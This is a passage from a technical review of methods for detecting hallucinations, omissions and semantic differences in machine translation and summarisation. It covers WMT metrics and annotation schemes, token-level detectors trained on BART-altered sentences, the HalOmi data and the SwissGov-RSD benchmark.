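The overlap scores did better than in recent years, and Lavie and colleagues are not sure why. They had chosen long and difficult passages in an unusually wide range of languages. Some developers had also tuned their translation systems to score well on learned metrics, which makes those metrics less informative. With these systems excluded, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and matched BLEU.

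Sentinel-cand is a control metric that scores a translation without using the source, so it cannot measure faithfulness, such as whether "3 pm" or "5 pm" is correct. It still agreed with human ratings slightly more often than CometKiwi, which does use the source, and its lead in comparing systems grew when the organisers excluded tuned systems (0.684 against 0.551). Bad translations are often badly written, so a metric can predict many human ratings from the quality of the writing alone. Agreement with human ratings therefore doesn't show that a metric checks the translation against the source.

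### Marking errors by hand

Human annotators at WMT follow either Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) or Error Span Annotation (ESA). Under both sets of rules, they read the source alongside the translation and highlight each error in the translation. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), the interface also let annotators highlight the source words that an error corresponds to, or declare the translation free of errors.

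An MQM annotator gives each error a category, such as mistranslation, addition, omission, grammar or punctuation, and a severity. A minor error leaves the message intact, while a major error changes or obscures the meaning. The score generally drops by 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In the Lyon example, an annotator would mark "5" as a major mistranslation, for a score of −5. A minor error elsewhere in the sentence, such as an awkward phrase, would lower the score to −6.

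ESA drops the error categories. Annotators mark error spans and their severities, then choose an overall score from 0 to 100 on a slider. The guidance describes 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect. Choosing the score themselves lets annotators take the context into account, but two people may disagree about how much one wrong hour should lower the score of an otherwise perfect notice.

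Some detectors predict only spans. To compare them with systems that predict scores, WMT subtracts 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, so the Lyon translation scores 90. A major error that covers the entire passage reduces the score to 0.

MQM and ESA both cover spelling, style and grammar errors as well as unfaithful content. MQM categories would let a researcher pick out additions and mistranslations, the errors closest to extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations respectively. ESA labels don't distinguish these types of error, so a detector's score on them measures how well it finds translation errors of every kind.

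### Translations detached from their source

Many translation researchers reserve the word "hallucination" for output that is detached from its source. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, give the example of a German complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm, for which the system's English output was about a hotel in the city centre, close to the train station. By their definition, translating "15 heures" as "5 pm" is a mistranslation and not a hallucination, because it is a failed attempt to translate the source.

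Such detached translations are rare, and earlier researchers had often provoked them by corrupting the input or the training data. To find ones that occurred naturally, Guerreiro and colleagues trained a German–English model on two-thirds of a corpus of 5.8 million sentence pairs. They removed poorly aligned pairs from the remaining third, which left about 1.3 million sentences for the model to translate.

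They then scored the translations with each detection method they wanted to compare. For each method, they took the 250 most suspicious translations and a random 250 from roughly the most suspicious 5,000. Professional translators annotated the resulting 3,415 translations. Even in this selection, 2,048 were correct. Another 1,073 had less serious errors, and 294 were hallucinations: 118 had nothing to do with the source, 90 were mostly unrelated to it, and 86 repeated words or phrases senselessly.

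The best method that needed no reference was also one of the simplest. Seq-Logprob is the average log-probability that the translation model gave to the tokens it wrote:

Seq-Logprob = (1/L) × Σ log P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, x)

L is the number of tokens in the translation, yₖ is the token at position k, and x is the source sentence. A low value means the model had low confidence in the translation. The method found about as many hallucinations as an earlier version of COMET that used the reference translation.

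This seems to conflict with HaDes, in which BERT gave hallucinated words a higher average probability than consistent ones. But BERT's only input was the altered passage, whereas these probabilities depend on the source. Seq-Logprob doesn't need a human translation or a second model, but it still uses the aligned sentence.

COMET-QE, a quality estimation model that scores a translation against its source, found fewer than half as many hallucinations as COMET. It identified bad translations but did not rank those detached from the source below the rest. Requiring both COMET-QE and Seq-Logprob to flag a translation lost nearly 80 per cent of the hallucinations that Seq-Logprob found on its own. Zhou and colleagues' token-level detector also did poorly, and most of the translations it flagged were correct. Its training data consisted of fluent sentences with a few words replaced, which do not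 resemble hallucinations such as a complaint about tickets translated as a hotel description.

The translations for annotation were selected using the same detectors that are being compared. A hallucination that none of them flagged could not enter the dataset, so the results can't show how many hallucinations all of them missed.

Guerreiro and colleagues also used detection to repair translations. They took 200 translations that Seq-Logprob had flagged, generated ten alternatives for each, and kept the one that COMET-QE rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 per cent, and the share of hallucinations fell by about two-thirds. COMET-QE was a poor detector of hallucinations but better than Seq-Logprob at choosing a replacement.

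### Marking what is missing

Omissions leave no token in the output to highlight. If a system drops the time from the Lyon notice, one solution is to mark the missing words, "à 15 heures", in the source. Another is to give the whole translation a separate label, as WMT's 2026 format does with an omission field set to none, minor or major. This field is easy to fill in, but it doesn't record what is missing. Yeom and colleagues, whose AIP system competed at WMT in 2025, had a language model insert an empty tag in the output to represent an omission.

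*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) marks omissions in the source and hallucinations in the output. Its dataset covers 18 translation directions, to and from English for eight languages, including Arabic, German, Kashmiri and Yoruba, and both ways between Spanish and Yoruba. *OTTAWA* (2024), which uses word alignment to detect both kinds of error, reports that the *HalOmi* dataset has 2,865 translations, with 145 to 197 per direction.

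The translations came from a small version of Meta's NLLB-200 model. It rarely hallucinates in well-resourced languages, so Dale and colleagues added noisy online comments to the cleaner source texts. They sampled some translations at random and used existing detectors to find others that were likely to be bad. At least 3 per cent of the translations in every direction contain a hallucination, and at least 17 per cent have an omission but no hallucination. Because the translations were selected this way, these are not the model's normal error rates.

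Two professional translators per language annotated the data after passing a test. To separate hallucinations from mistranslations, they labeled a suspicious word a hallucination only if no source word belonged to the same category, was related to it in meaning, or could plausibly have led to it. They also recorded whether an error affected one or two words, a larger part of the sentence, or nearly all of it. In one extreme case, a German fragment about checked documents became "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying," so the whole output is a hallucination and the whole source is an omission.

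Dale and colleagues discarded translations that were garbled or in the wrong language. They point out that a reader can recognise incomprehensible text without seeing the source, whereas hallucinations and omissions exist only in relation to the source.

Detectors of whole-sentence errors were scored by how often they ranked a more serious case above a less serious one, where guessing would score 0.5. The best scores for hallucinations were 0.89 in the well-resourced languages and 0.79 in the less-resourced ones. Seq-Logprob was the most dependable of the older methods. A method based on unusual attention patterns, which had done well in German–English research, scored close to 0.5, and one based on textual entailment fell to that level in the less-resourced languages.

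Omissions were harder to detect. The best method estimated how much each source token had contributed to the output, on the assumption that the model had ignored tokens that contributed little. Both this method and the annotation mark omitted content in the source sentence.

### Error spans at WMT 2025

The WMT 2025 competition also asked systems to find error spans and label them as major or minor. Lavie and colleagues pooled all the characters in a language pair and calculated F1 for the marked ones, giving half credit for a character marked with the wrong severity. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, a second person had annotated the same translations, so the organisers could score that person's annotations the same way.

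The table gives F1 in per cent for some of the pairs. xCOMET-XXL is a learned metric that also marks spans. AIP prompts OpenAI's reasoning models, and GemSpanEval is a version of Gemma 3 that Juraska and colleagues trained on annotations from earlier years.

| Language pair | xCOMET-XXL | AIP | GemSpanEval | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | 5.9 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 12.0 |
| English–Chinese | 6.8 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
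| English–Czech | 10.6 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 18.2 |
| Czech–German | 8.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| English–Icelandic | 28.7 | 14.6 | 22.3 | 38.2 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11.5 | 4.6 | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| English–Maasai | 17.3 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 93.4 |

GemSpanEval had the best average over all 16 pairs, 13.5 per cent. Lavie and colleagues give the second annotator's average as 47.5 per cent, though the 14 scores they list average about 40 per cent. They conclude that there is a large gap between detectors and people, and either average supports this.

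Much of that gap comes from a few languages. Some systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, used the wrong script for Serbian, or mixed languages instead of writing Bhojpuri. Annotators often marked these passages, and many Maasai translations, as wrong from beginning to end. When two annotators both mark everything, they agree perfectly about the boundaries. Without these four languages, the second annotator's average falls to about 27 per cent and GemSpanEval's to about 10. In Japanese and Chinese, the second annotator agreed with the first only slightly more than AIP did.

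The method of averaging affects scores as much as the choice of languages. When Lavie and colleagues calculated F1 for each passage and averaged the results, the second annotator's Japanese score rose from 12 to 64 per cent, and AIP's from 10 to 45. This is most likely because a passage in which neither party marks an error counts as perfect agreement.

### New scoring and new annotators in 2026

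*Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella et al., 2026) argues that some widely used ways of scoring spans are unsuitable and proposes "match with partial overlap and partial credit" (MPP). MPP pairs each predicted span with at most one gold span, calculates precision and recall from the characters they share, and averages over spans instead of characters.

Suppose one translation has a 4-character error and another is wrong throughout its 100 characters. A detector that finds only the long error has a character-level recall of 100/104, or 0.96. Its recall under MPP is 0.50, because it found one of the two errors. MPP therefore prevents a few entirely wrong passages from dominating the score. WMT adopted MPP for 2026 and gave minor errors a quarter of the weight of major ones.

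The findings appeared at the conference in October 2026 under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), another study from the same month, raises doubts about the gold labels. Three professional linguists independently marked errors in 600 English–Russian translations from earlier WMT competitions. The researchers kept two sets of marks as gold labels and scored everyone else against them.

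| Annotator or detector | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 44.3 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| WMT's annotators | 61.9 | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 36.4 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| ORBIT, one model | 46.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 |
| ORBIT, three models | 45.8 | 60.3 | 52.1 |

WMT's annotators found only about an eighth of the errors that the linguists marked. Some of the difference comes from their instructions, since the linguists used a finer scale of severity and compared two translations of each source. But even among serious errors, WMT's annotators found only 27 per cent, while the third linguist found 65 per cent. If their work in other languages is similar, some of the "false alarms" in the 2025 competition were probably real errors missing from the gold labels.

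ORBIT is Popov and colleagues' own set of prompts for large language models. One version uses GPT-5.4 alone, and the other combines the output of three models. Both agree with the linguists more closely than the third linguist does, at about a twentieth of the cost. Part of this agreement may reflect the linguists' annotation habits, because the prompts include examples that professionals annotated under the same rules. In a test with the earlier GPT-5.2, examples from WMT's annotators lowered F1 from 39.3 to 37.0 per cent. The linguists were still better at deciding which of two translations was better overall, with 75 per cent accuracy against 69 for the three-model version.

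Combining detectors does not always help. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which describes an error detector for dialectal Arabic, tried extending the detector's marks to characters that at least two other systems had flagged. The score fell slightly, from 0.498 to 0.495. The detector's remaining mistakes were mostly missed errors and false alarms, not correct spans with the wrong category. Agreement between systems can help choose among the spans they propose, but it can't recover an error that none of them detected.

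## Zhou and colleagues: token labels checked against the source

While WMT's annotators mark translation errors of every kind, including punctuation, Zhou and colleagues check only whether the source supports each word of an output. Their token-level benchmark appeared in 2021, a year before HaDes, and detectors can read the source. The benchmark has six test sets, two of Chinese–English machine translations and four of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

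### Labelling the translations

Translation systems are especially prone to hallucination when translating text unlike their training data, so Zhou and colleagues trained two systems on about 4.8 million sentence pairs from law, news and subtitles, but only 870 pairs from patents. One was a standard Transformer, the usual neural network design for translation, trained from scratch, and the other was mBART, which had already been trained on text in many languages. Both translated the same 250 sentences, 150 from patents and 100 from texts about COVID-19.

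Three bilingual annotators saw the Chinese source, a human translation and the machine output, without knowing which system had produced it. They marked any words that the source did not support, and labelled each translation as faithful, hallucinated or incomprehensible. Zhou and colleagues discarded 18 incomprehensible translations and counted a word as hallucinated if at least two annotators had marked it.

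As in Mu-SHROOM, annotators had to mark as few words as possible. Suppose John likes Mary but she does not like him, and the output is "John likes Mary, and Mary likes John". Only "and" and the second "likes" are hallucinated.

Annotators also had to accept any reading that the source allowed, whatever the subject of the text. One Chinese word can mean either "chest" or "breast", so the translation "My breast hurt badly today" counted as faithful even though the human translator wrote "chest". Annotators could see both the source and the reference, but the source took precedence.

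Agreement was only moderate, with Fleiss's kappa averaging 0.56 for the word labels and 0.67 for the verdicts on whole sentences. Zhou and colleagues suggest that annotators struggled to tell ungrammatical translations from hallucinated ones, and sometimes did not understand the patents. In one patent, a swivel joint sits on an end surface of a drive plate. The translation has a "rotation hinged" that sits "on a trail that has a preface state". The majority marked "hinged", "trail", "preface" and "state" as hallucinated. But "hinged" could also be a clumsy attempt at "joint", and it is unclear why "that has a" should be any better supported than the words around it. Annotators can agree that such a sentence contains a hallucination and still mark different words.

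### Labels for the summaries

For the summaries, Zhou and colleagues reused the spans from the BBC study by Maynez and colleagues. The annotators in that study had practised in two pilot rounds and were told to judge only hallucinations, not the quality of the summary. They marked each unsupported span as intrinsic or extrinsic. One article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but a system wrote that "Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. "Nigel" is extrinsic because the name appears nowhere in the article.

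Zhou and colleagues merged the two types and took a majority vote on each word. They left out the journalists' own sentences, leaving 500 summaries from each of four systems: PtGen, TConvS2S, a Transformer trained from scratch, and BERTS2S, which was initialised from BERT.

Kappa was between 0.79 and 0.83 for the merged labels, and between 0.67 and 0.73 when Maynez and colleagues treated faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic as three separate categories. Annotators therefore seem to have disagreed about the type of error as well as about whether there was one.

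The summary labels are more consistent than the translation labels, but also coarser. Marked spans averaged 6.1 to 8.5 words, depending on the system, in summaries that average about 20 words. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) points out that annotators often marked an entire summary, including correct names, if it misrepresented the article. The translation annotators would have had to leave those names unmarked, so the six test sets don't share one standard for where a hallucination begins and ends.

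Some later evaluations do not use the spans. *Thomson* (2026) uses 1,250 items from the BBC study to test language models, but checks only whether each summary as a whole is faithful.

### Making training data with BART

Zhou and colleagues had no large set of human labels for training, so they altered correct sentences automatically. They started with the target side of a parallel corpus, such as the English translation of a Chinese sentence. A program hid a random share of its words, up to 60 per cent for translations and 40 per cent for summaries, and replaced some others with random words. BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text, then rebuilt the sentence without access to the source, filling the gaps with words that seemed to fit.

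A second program labelled the changes using edit distance, the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one sentence into another. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the altered sentence and the first j words of the original, then

D(i, j) = min[D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c]

The three options are to delete a word from the altered sentence, insert a word from the original, or pair a word from each. The penalty c is 0 if the paired words are identical and 1 if they differ. The program works through both sentences, then traces back the sequence of options with the lowest total penalty and labels every deleted or substituted word as hallucinated.

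Suppose the original is "The meeting will take place on Thursday in Lyon", and BART rebuilds it as "The annual gathering will take place on Tuesday in Lyon". The first words match, so D(1, 1) = 0. Deleting "annual" gives D(2, 1) = 1, and replacing "gathering" with "meeting" gives D(3, 2) = 2. The only other change is the weekday, so the total distance is 3.

| Altered sentence | The | annual | gathering | will | take | place | on | Tuesday | in | Lyon |
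|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The | – | meeting | will | take | place | on | Thursday | in | Lyon |
| Operation | keep | delete | substitute | keep | keep | keep | keep | substitute | keep | keep |
| Edit-distance label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The label on "gathering" is wrong because the word is an acceptable translation of the French *réunion*. The program compares only the two English sentences, so it treats a synonym like any other change.

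Edit distance can also miss a real error. If BART turns "this is not a book" into "this is a book", restoring the original only requires inserting "not", so no word receives a label. Human annotators following the guidelines would mark "this is". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance does not always give correct labels, but found it good enough for training.

### Teaching the detector to use the source

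Zhou and colleagues based the detector for translations on XLM-R and the one for summaries on RoBERTa. In training, each detector received the source, the original target sentence and the altered one, and learned to predict the labels of the altered sentence. A detector could find the changes by comparing the two target sentences and ignoring the source, so they randomly removed words from the original target sentence, 30 per cent for translations and 50 per cent for summaries.

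For translations, Zhou and colleagues also had BART alter a machine translation of the source instead of the human one. The detector still received the human translation, but many differences between it and the altered sentence were now harmless, so comparing them was less useful. This change raised F1 on the Transformer's translations from 63.7 to 65.8 per cent.

The same approach worked poorly on summaries. Starting from machine-written summaries lowered F1 on one test set from 61.7 to 38.2 per cent, probably because the summarisation model had also hallucinated and its hallucinations were then labelled as correct. Removing the reference from training also gave poor results on summaries, although it made little difference for translations.

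### What the detectors scored

The table gives F1 scores in per cent. The scores for marking every word as hallucinated are determined by the share of words that are hallucinated. The simple methods flag words they cannot match to the source through word alignment, exact matches or synonyms. The table shows the best of these methods for each test set.

| Test set | Hallucinated words (%) | Marking every word | Best simple method | Detector with source | Detector with source and reference |
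|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, Transformer | 18.1 | 30.7 | 29.5 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Translations, mBART | 11.1 | 20.0 | 9.9 | 41.9 | 46.8 |
| Summaries, PtGen | 46.1 | 63.1 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 63.9 |
| Summaries, TConvS2S | 52.9 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Summaries, Transformer | 46.7 | 63.7 | 58.7 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| Summaries, BERTS2S | 37.5 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 55.9 |

The detector does well on translations, scoring about twice as high as a baseline that marks every word as hallucinated. On summaries it does no better than that baseline overall, and it does worse on two of the four sets. It still learned something about summaries, since it got an F1 of 63.7 per cent on PtGen's by flagging 57 per cent of the words, while flagging the same number at random would give about 51 per cent.

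Zhou and colleagues obtained their highest summary scores, between 56.5 and 69.4 per cent, by also flagging every word that the synonym method flagged. But the precision and recall they report imply that this combination flags about four-fifths of all words, which would be of little use to an editor. RoBERTa could read only 512 tokens, so the detector never saw the end of many articles, and a correct detail from the missing part would have looked unsupported.

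Across the six sets, the share of words the detector flagged had a correlation of 0.986 with the true share. This figure overstates the detector's accuracy because it is based on only six points, and much of the correlation comes from the large gap between translations and summaries. On summaries, the detector overestimated the share by 5 to 11 percentage points.

Other researchers have used the detector as an annotator. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) used it to label generated summaries and more than 10,000 reference summaries. On the four summary test sets, the human majority had accepted between 37 and 50 per cent of the words the detector flagged.

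Training on human labels improves the detector considerably. Zhou and colleagues also tested it on English–German data from a 2018 WMT competition in marking wrongly translated words. Its F1 for wrong words was 37.1 per cent after training on artificial errors and 50.8 per cent after training on 13,442 labelled translations. The competition's winner scored 48.0 per cent.

### What the reference adds

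A human translation raised F1 only from 65.8 to 66.1 per cent on the Transformer's output, but from 41.9 to 46.8 per cent on mBART's. The precision and recall printed with the 46.8 would give an F1 of 47.8, so one of the three numbers is probably a misprint, but the gain is about five or six points either way.

In 1,000 words of mBART output, about 111 are hallucinated. Given only the source, the detector finds 40 of them and wrongly flags 41 other words. Given the reference as well, it finds 60 and wrongly flags 78, so only about a third of the additional flags are correct. Recall also rises and precision falls on all six test sets, as one would expect if the detector treats some harmless differences from the reference as errors.

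These results suggest that a detector with access to the source can work without a reference, at least for the cruder errors of a weak translation system. A reference may be more useful for a better system such as mBART, whose errors are rarer and perhaps subtler. The test may also unfairly favor detectors that use the reference, because the annotators could see the same human translations.

The experiment provides less evidence about how much the source helps, because every version of the detector had access to it. Zhou and colleagues did not test a version given only the output, or only the output and the reference. The detector could have earned some of its score by picking up on odd English, such as "preface state", without using the Chinese.

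Maynez and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison by measuring how closely several automatic scores for summaries correlated with human judgements of faithfulness. ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, had correlations between 0.16 and 0.20. A model that estimated whether the article implied the summary reached 0.43. Another method, which used the article to answer questions generated from the summary, reached only 0.04, so using the source does not guarantee a higher correlation.

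A reference can also do harm. Marfurt and Henderson (2022), in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, ran the BBC-trained detector on two datasets of CNN and Daily Mail summaries. FRANK has 250 summaries, in which only 0.4 per cent of words are hallucinated. TLHD-CNNDM has 150 sentences chosen because they seemed likely to contain hallucinations, and 14.2 per cent of its words are hallucinated.

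| Dataset | Marking every word | Detector with source | Detector with source and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 0.7 | 16.5 | 6.8 |
| TLHD-CNNDM | 24.9 | 39.6 | 26.7 |

These are F1 scores in per cent at each detector's best threshold. On TLHD-CNNDM, adding the reference removed most of the detector's advantage over marking every word, probably because good summaries of a long article can select different facts, whereas good translations of a sentence have to convey the same ones. Even without the reference, the detector's best F1 on this dataset was only slightly higher than the 39.4 achieved by a program that looked for matching words in the article. Marfurt and Henderson also found that every method they tested performed poorly on intrinsic hallucinations, whose words often appear in the source.

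The original six sets have other limits. The translations cover one language direction and fewer than 500 outputs, so a difference of 0.3 points between two conditions means little. All the systems predate today's large language models. Huang and Lane include the data in SHAM-Bench but warn that modern models make significantly different errors. In that benchmark, a prompted GPT-5-mini leads on the translations with an F1 of 0.44 (averaged differently).

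### Leaving bad words out of training

Token labels can also improve a translation system. In self-training, one system translates many new sentences, and researchers train a second system on the results. The second system can then learn the first one's mistakes. For example, the system trained on only 870 patent pairs translated a phrase about the first resistor as "the first capital".

The usual remedy is to discard suspicious sentence pairs. Zhou and colleagues kept them but ignored the flagged words when calculating the training loss:

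loss = −Σ (1 − hₜ) × log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source sentence, yₜ is the word at position t, and hₜ is 1 if the detector flagged that word and 0 if not. The new system still learns from the rest of the sentence about the resistor but is not rewarded for predicting "capital". Deleting the flagged words worked less well, probably because it left many sentences ungrammatical.

The first system translated Chinese patent sentences from a pool of 2.9 million. The table shows results on 1,500 test sentences, with BLEU scored from 0 to 100. In some versions, the researchers also added random noise to the source sentences, a technique already known to help self-training.

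| Training method | BLEU | Words flagged as hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| Self-training | 19.3 | 10.0 |
| Self-training with noise | 20.0 | 12.6 |
| Self-training, dropping whole sentences | 19.9 | 8.3 |
| Self-training, ignoring flagged words | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| Self-training with noise, ignoring flagged words | 21.0 | 7.3 |

The best version gained 1.7 BLEU points over ordinary self-training and 1.0 over the best alternative. The fall in hallucinations is less convincing, because the detector that measured it was also used to select which words to ignore during training. A system trained to avoid the words that this detector flags would score well even if the detector were often wrong. The BLEU gains do not have this problem, because BLEU compares the output with human translations.

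*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the idea to summarisation by using span labels to train models, though it describes span-level labelling as still relatively underexplored.

Zhou and colleagues also used their detector to clean parallel corpora scraped from the web, in which the English side often contains material missing from the other side. They took Nepali–English and Sinhala–English data from a 2019 WMT competition, selected the most promising sentence pairs with an existing scoring method, and again ignored flagged words in training. Their systems reached BLEU scores of 7.4 for Nepali and 8.1 for Sinhala, better than the best competition entry but still very low.

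The benefit was greatest when the data were noisiest. With 10 million English words of Sinhala data, ordinary training failed almost completely, scoring 0.14 BLEU, while training that ignored flagged words scored 5.18. In Nepali, however, both methods got much worse beyond 2 million words. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many of the added pairs were not Nepali and English. Ignoring individual words can help only when the translation is at least partly correct.

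## SwissGov-RSD: differences between versions of one document

Zhou and colleagues' annotators marked words only in the output because they judged it against the source. With two language versions of a government web page, neither is the standard for the other. An office may update the German page and forget the English one, so that each contains information the other lacks, though neither is necessarily wrong.

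*SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) is a benchmark built from such pages. RSD stands for recognising semantic differences. Given two related documents in different languages, a detector has to find the tokens in each whose meaning has no match in the other. In one example from the annotation guidelines, a German line dates a page's last change to 8 February 2021, while the French line gives 12 April 2024. Annotators mark both dates, even though both can be correct.

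Marking both versions also captures omissions. For example, one German page has a paragraph about locating emergency calls that is missing from the English page, so the annotator marks the German paragraph. But the marks don't show which page needs correcting.

Briakou and Carpuat (2020), in *Detecting Fine-Grained Cross-Lingual Semantic Divergences without Supervision by Learning to Rank*, had already tried marking differences in both texts, working with single sentences. Their annotators read 1,039 English–French sentence pairs from Wikipedia and highlighted the words in each sentence that conveyed something missing from the other. They judged 64 per cent of the pairs to differ in meaning, although researchers treat the source corpus as parallel. The annotators often highlighted different words, and the average token-level F1 between them was only 0.34.

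### Pages from the Swiss government

Wastl and colleagues collected pages from admin.ch, the Swiss government's website, that were available in English, German, French and Italian. They left out Romansh, the fourth national language, because too few pages had a Romansh version. After discarding 11 faulty pages, they had 224, including 86 from the Federal Office of Energy and 49 from the Federal Chancellery. They paired the English version of each page with each of the other three, making 672 document pairs. The texts average about 400 words, and the longest has 2,837.

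Annotators selected the differing words on one or both sides and gave each difference a label from 1 to 5. Unmarked text counts as 0.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly equivalent, with unimportant differences | Swiss people (German), the Swiss electorate (English) |
| 2 | Roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing | Federal Chancellery (French), Swiss Federal Chancellery (English) |
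| 3 | Not equivalent, but some details are shared | Two children (French), two daughters (English) |
| 4 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic | The two dates of last change |
| 5 | Completely dissimilar, or missing from the other side | A politician's election to the Federal Council, only in English |

Two computational linguistics students annotated the documents for each language pair. Each took half, plus 25 that both annotated so that Wastl and colleagues could measure their agreement.

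| | English–German | English–French | English–Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 between annotators, English page | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| F1 between annotators, other page | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation over all tokens | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

The annotators agreed more on how large a difference was than on where it began and ended. Where their spans overlapped by at least half, their labels correlated at 0.76 to 0.90. But one English–German annotator marked 348 spans in the shared documents and the other marked 139, partly because one marked single words where the other marked whole phrases.

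The English–German correlation was originally 0.09. Wastl and colleagues judged one annotator's work to be below average and had a new annotator redo it, which raised the correlation to 0.56. Redoing the work was sensible, but the change shows how much the labels depend on the individual annotator. About nine in ten documents had only one annotator, so their gold labels reflect that person's habits.

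### How it compares with hallucination benchmarks

Wastl and colleagues write that HaDes and Mu-SHROOM include semantic errors but "are not parallel". This is true of Mu-SHROOM but only partly true of HaDes, because its annotators saw an aligned original text, although its detectors are not given one.

Datasets of translation errors contain aligned texts, and some of the errors they record are differences in meaning. Other multilingual collections of Swiss texts have no token labels for such differences. Wastl and colleagues describe SwissGov-RSD as the first dataset for this task to combine human token labels, whole documents and two languages.

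### Scoring a token by its best match

The main detection method comes from Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*. It needs no labelled examples. An encoder, which is a language model that reads text without writing any, turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Tokens with similar meanings in context should have similar embeddings. Cosine similarity measures this, and is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The score of a token *a* depends on its best match among all the tokens *b* in the other text:

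difference(a) = 1 − max cos(h(a), h(b))

Here h(a) and h(b) are the embeddings. Suppose the English version of a notice is "Public meeting Tuesday, Lyon" and the French version is "Réunion jeudi, Lyon". The similarities in this table are invented:

| | réunion | jeudi | Lyon | English token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| meeting | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
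| Tuesday | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| French token's score | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | |

"Public" has no good match, so its score is high. "Tuesday" scores only 0.25 because *jeudi* (Thursday) is also a weekday and appears in a similar context. A program that flagged only words scoring above 0.5 would miss the error in the day.

This problem would hardly affect the benchmark's score. The benchmark uses Spearman's rank correlation, as Mu-SHROOM does, so only the ranking of the tokens matters. If the gold labels are 5 for "Public", 4 for "Tuesday" and 0 for the other two English words, the correlation is still 0.95.

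Vamvas and Sennrich tested two other scores. The first measures how much more similar the two texts become when a token is left out. The second measures how much the other text helps a language model predict the token when it is hidden. If the other text lowers the model's prediction loss from 6 to 1.5, the difference score is 1 − (6 − 1.5)/6 = 0.25. This second method was competitive on longer English texts but took about 220 times as long as matching embeddings. Embedding matching gave the best results overall.

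### From synthetic documents to real ones

To test these methods, Vamvas and Sennrich adapted an existing set of English headlines and image captions. Annotators had divided pairs of sentences into phrases and rated the similarity of matching phrases from 0 to 5. Vamvas and Sennrich converted each rating to a difference label, 1 − rating/5, and treated opposites such as "higher" and "lower" as completely different.

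They then made the test harder in steps by adding paraphrases with no differences, joining unrelated sentences into documents of five, shuffling the sentences in one document, and finally machine-translating one side. The correlation for their best method fell from 0.64 to 0.57 over the first three steps, then to 0.34 with translation.

Wastl and colleagues ran 12 encoders and six large language models on this synthetic test, and ran most of them on the Swiss pages too. The table gives the rank correlations for some of these systems. The first three rows use the best-match score with different encoders. The fine-tuned models were trained on synthetic documents, and the ModernBERT version shown was trained on English–Italian ones.

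| System | English sentences | Shuffled English documents | Synthetic English–German | Swiss English–German | Swiss English–French | Swiss English–Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R with SimCSE | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| LaBSE | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
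| Llama 3.1 405B, prompted | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.29 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Every system did much worse on the Swiss pages. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had the best score on synthetic English–German documents, but its predictions had almost no correlation with the gold labels on the Swiss pages. The untrained best-match methods lost about half of their English–German score but still came out ahead. Their scores were far below the agreement between the two annotators, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.65.

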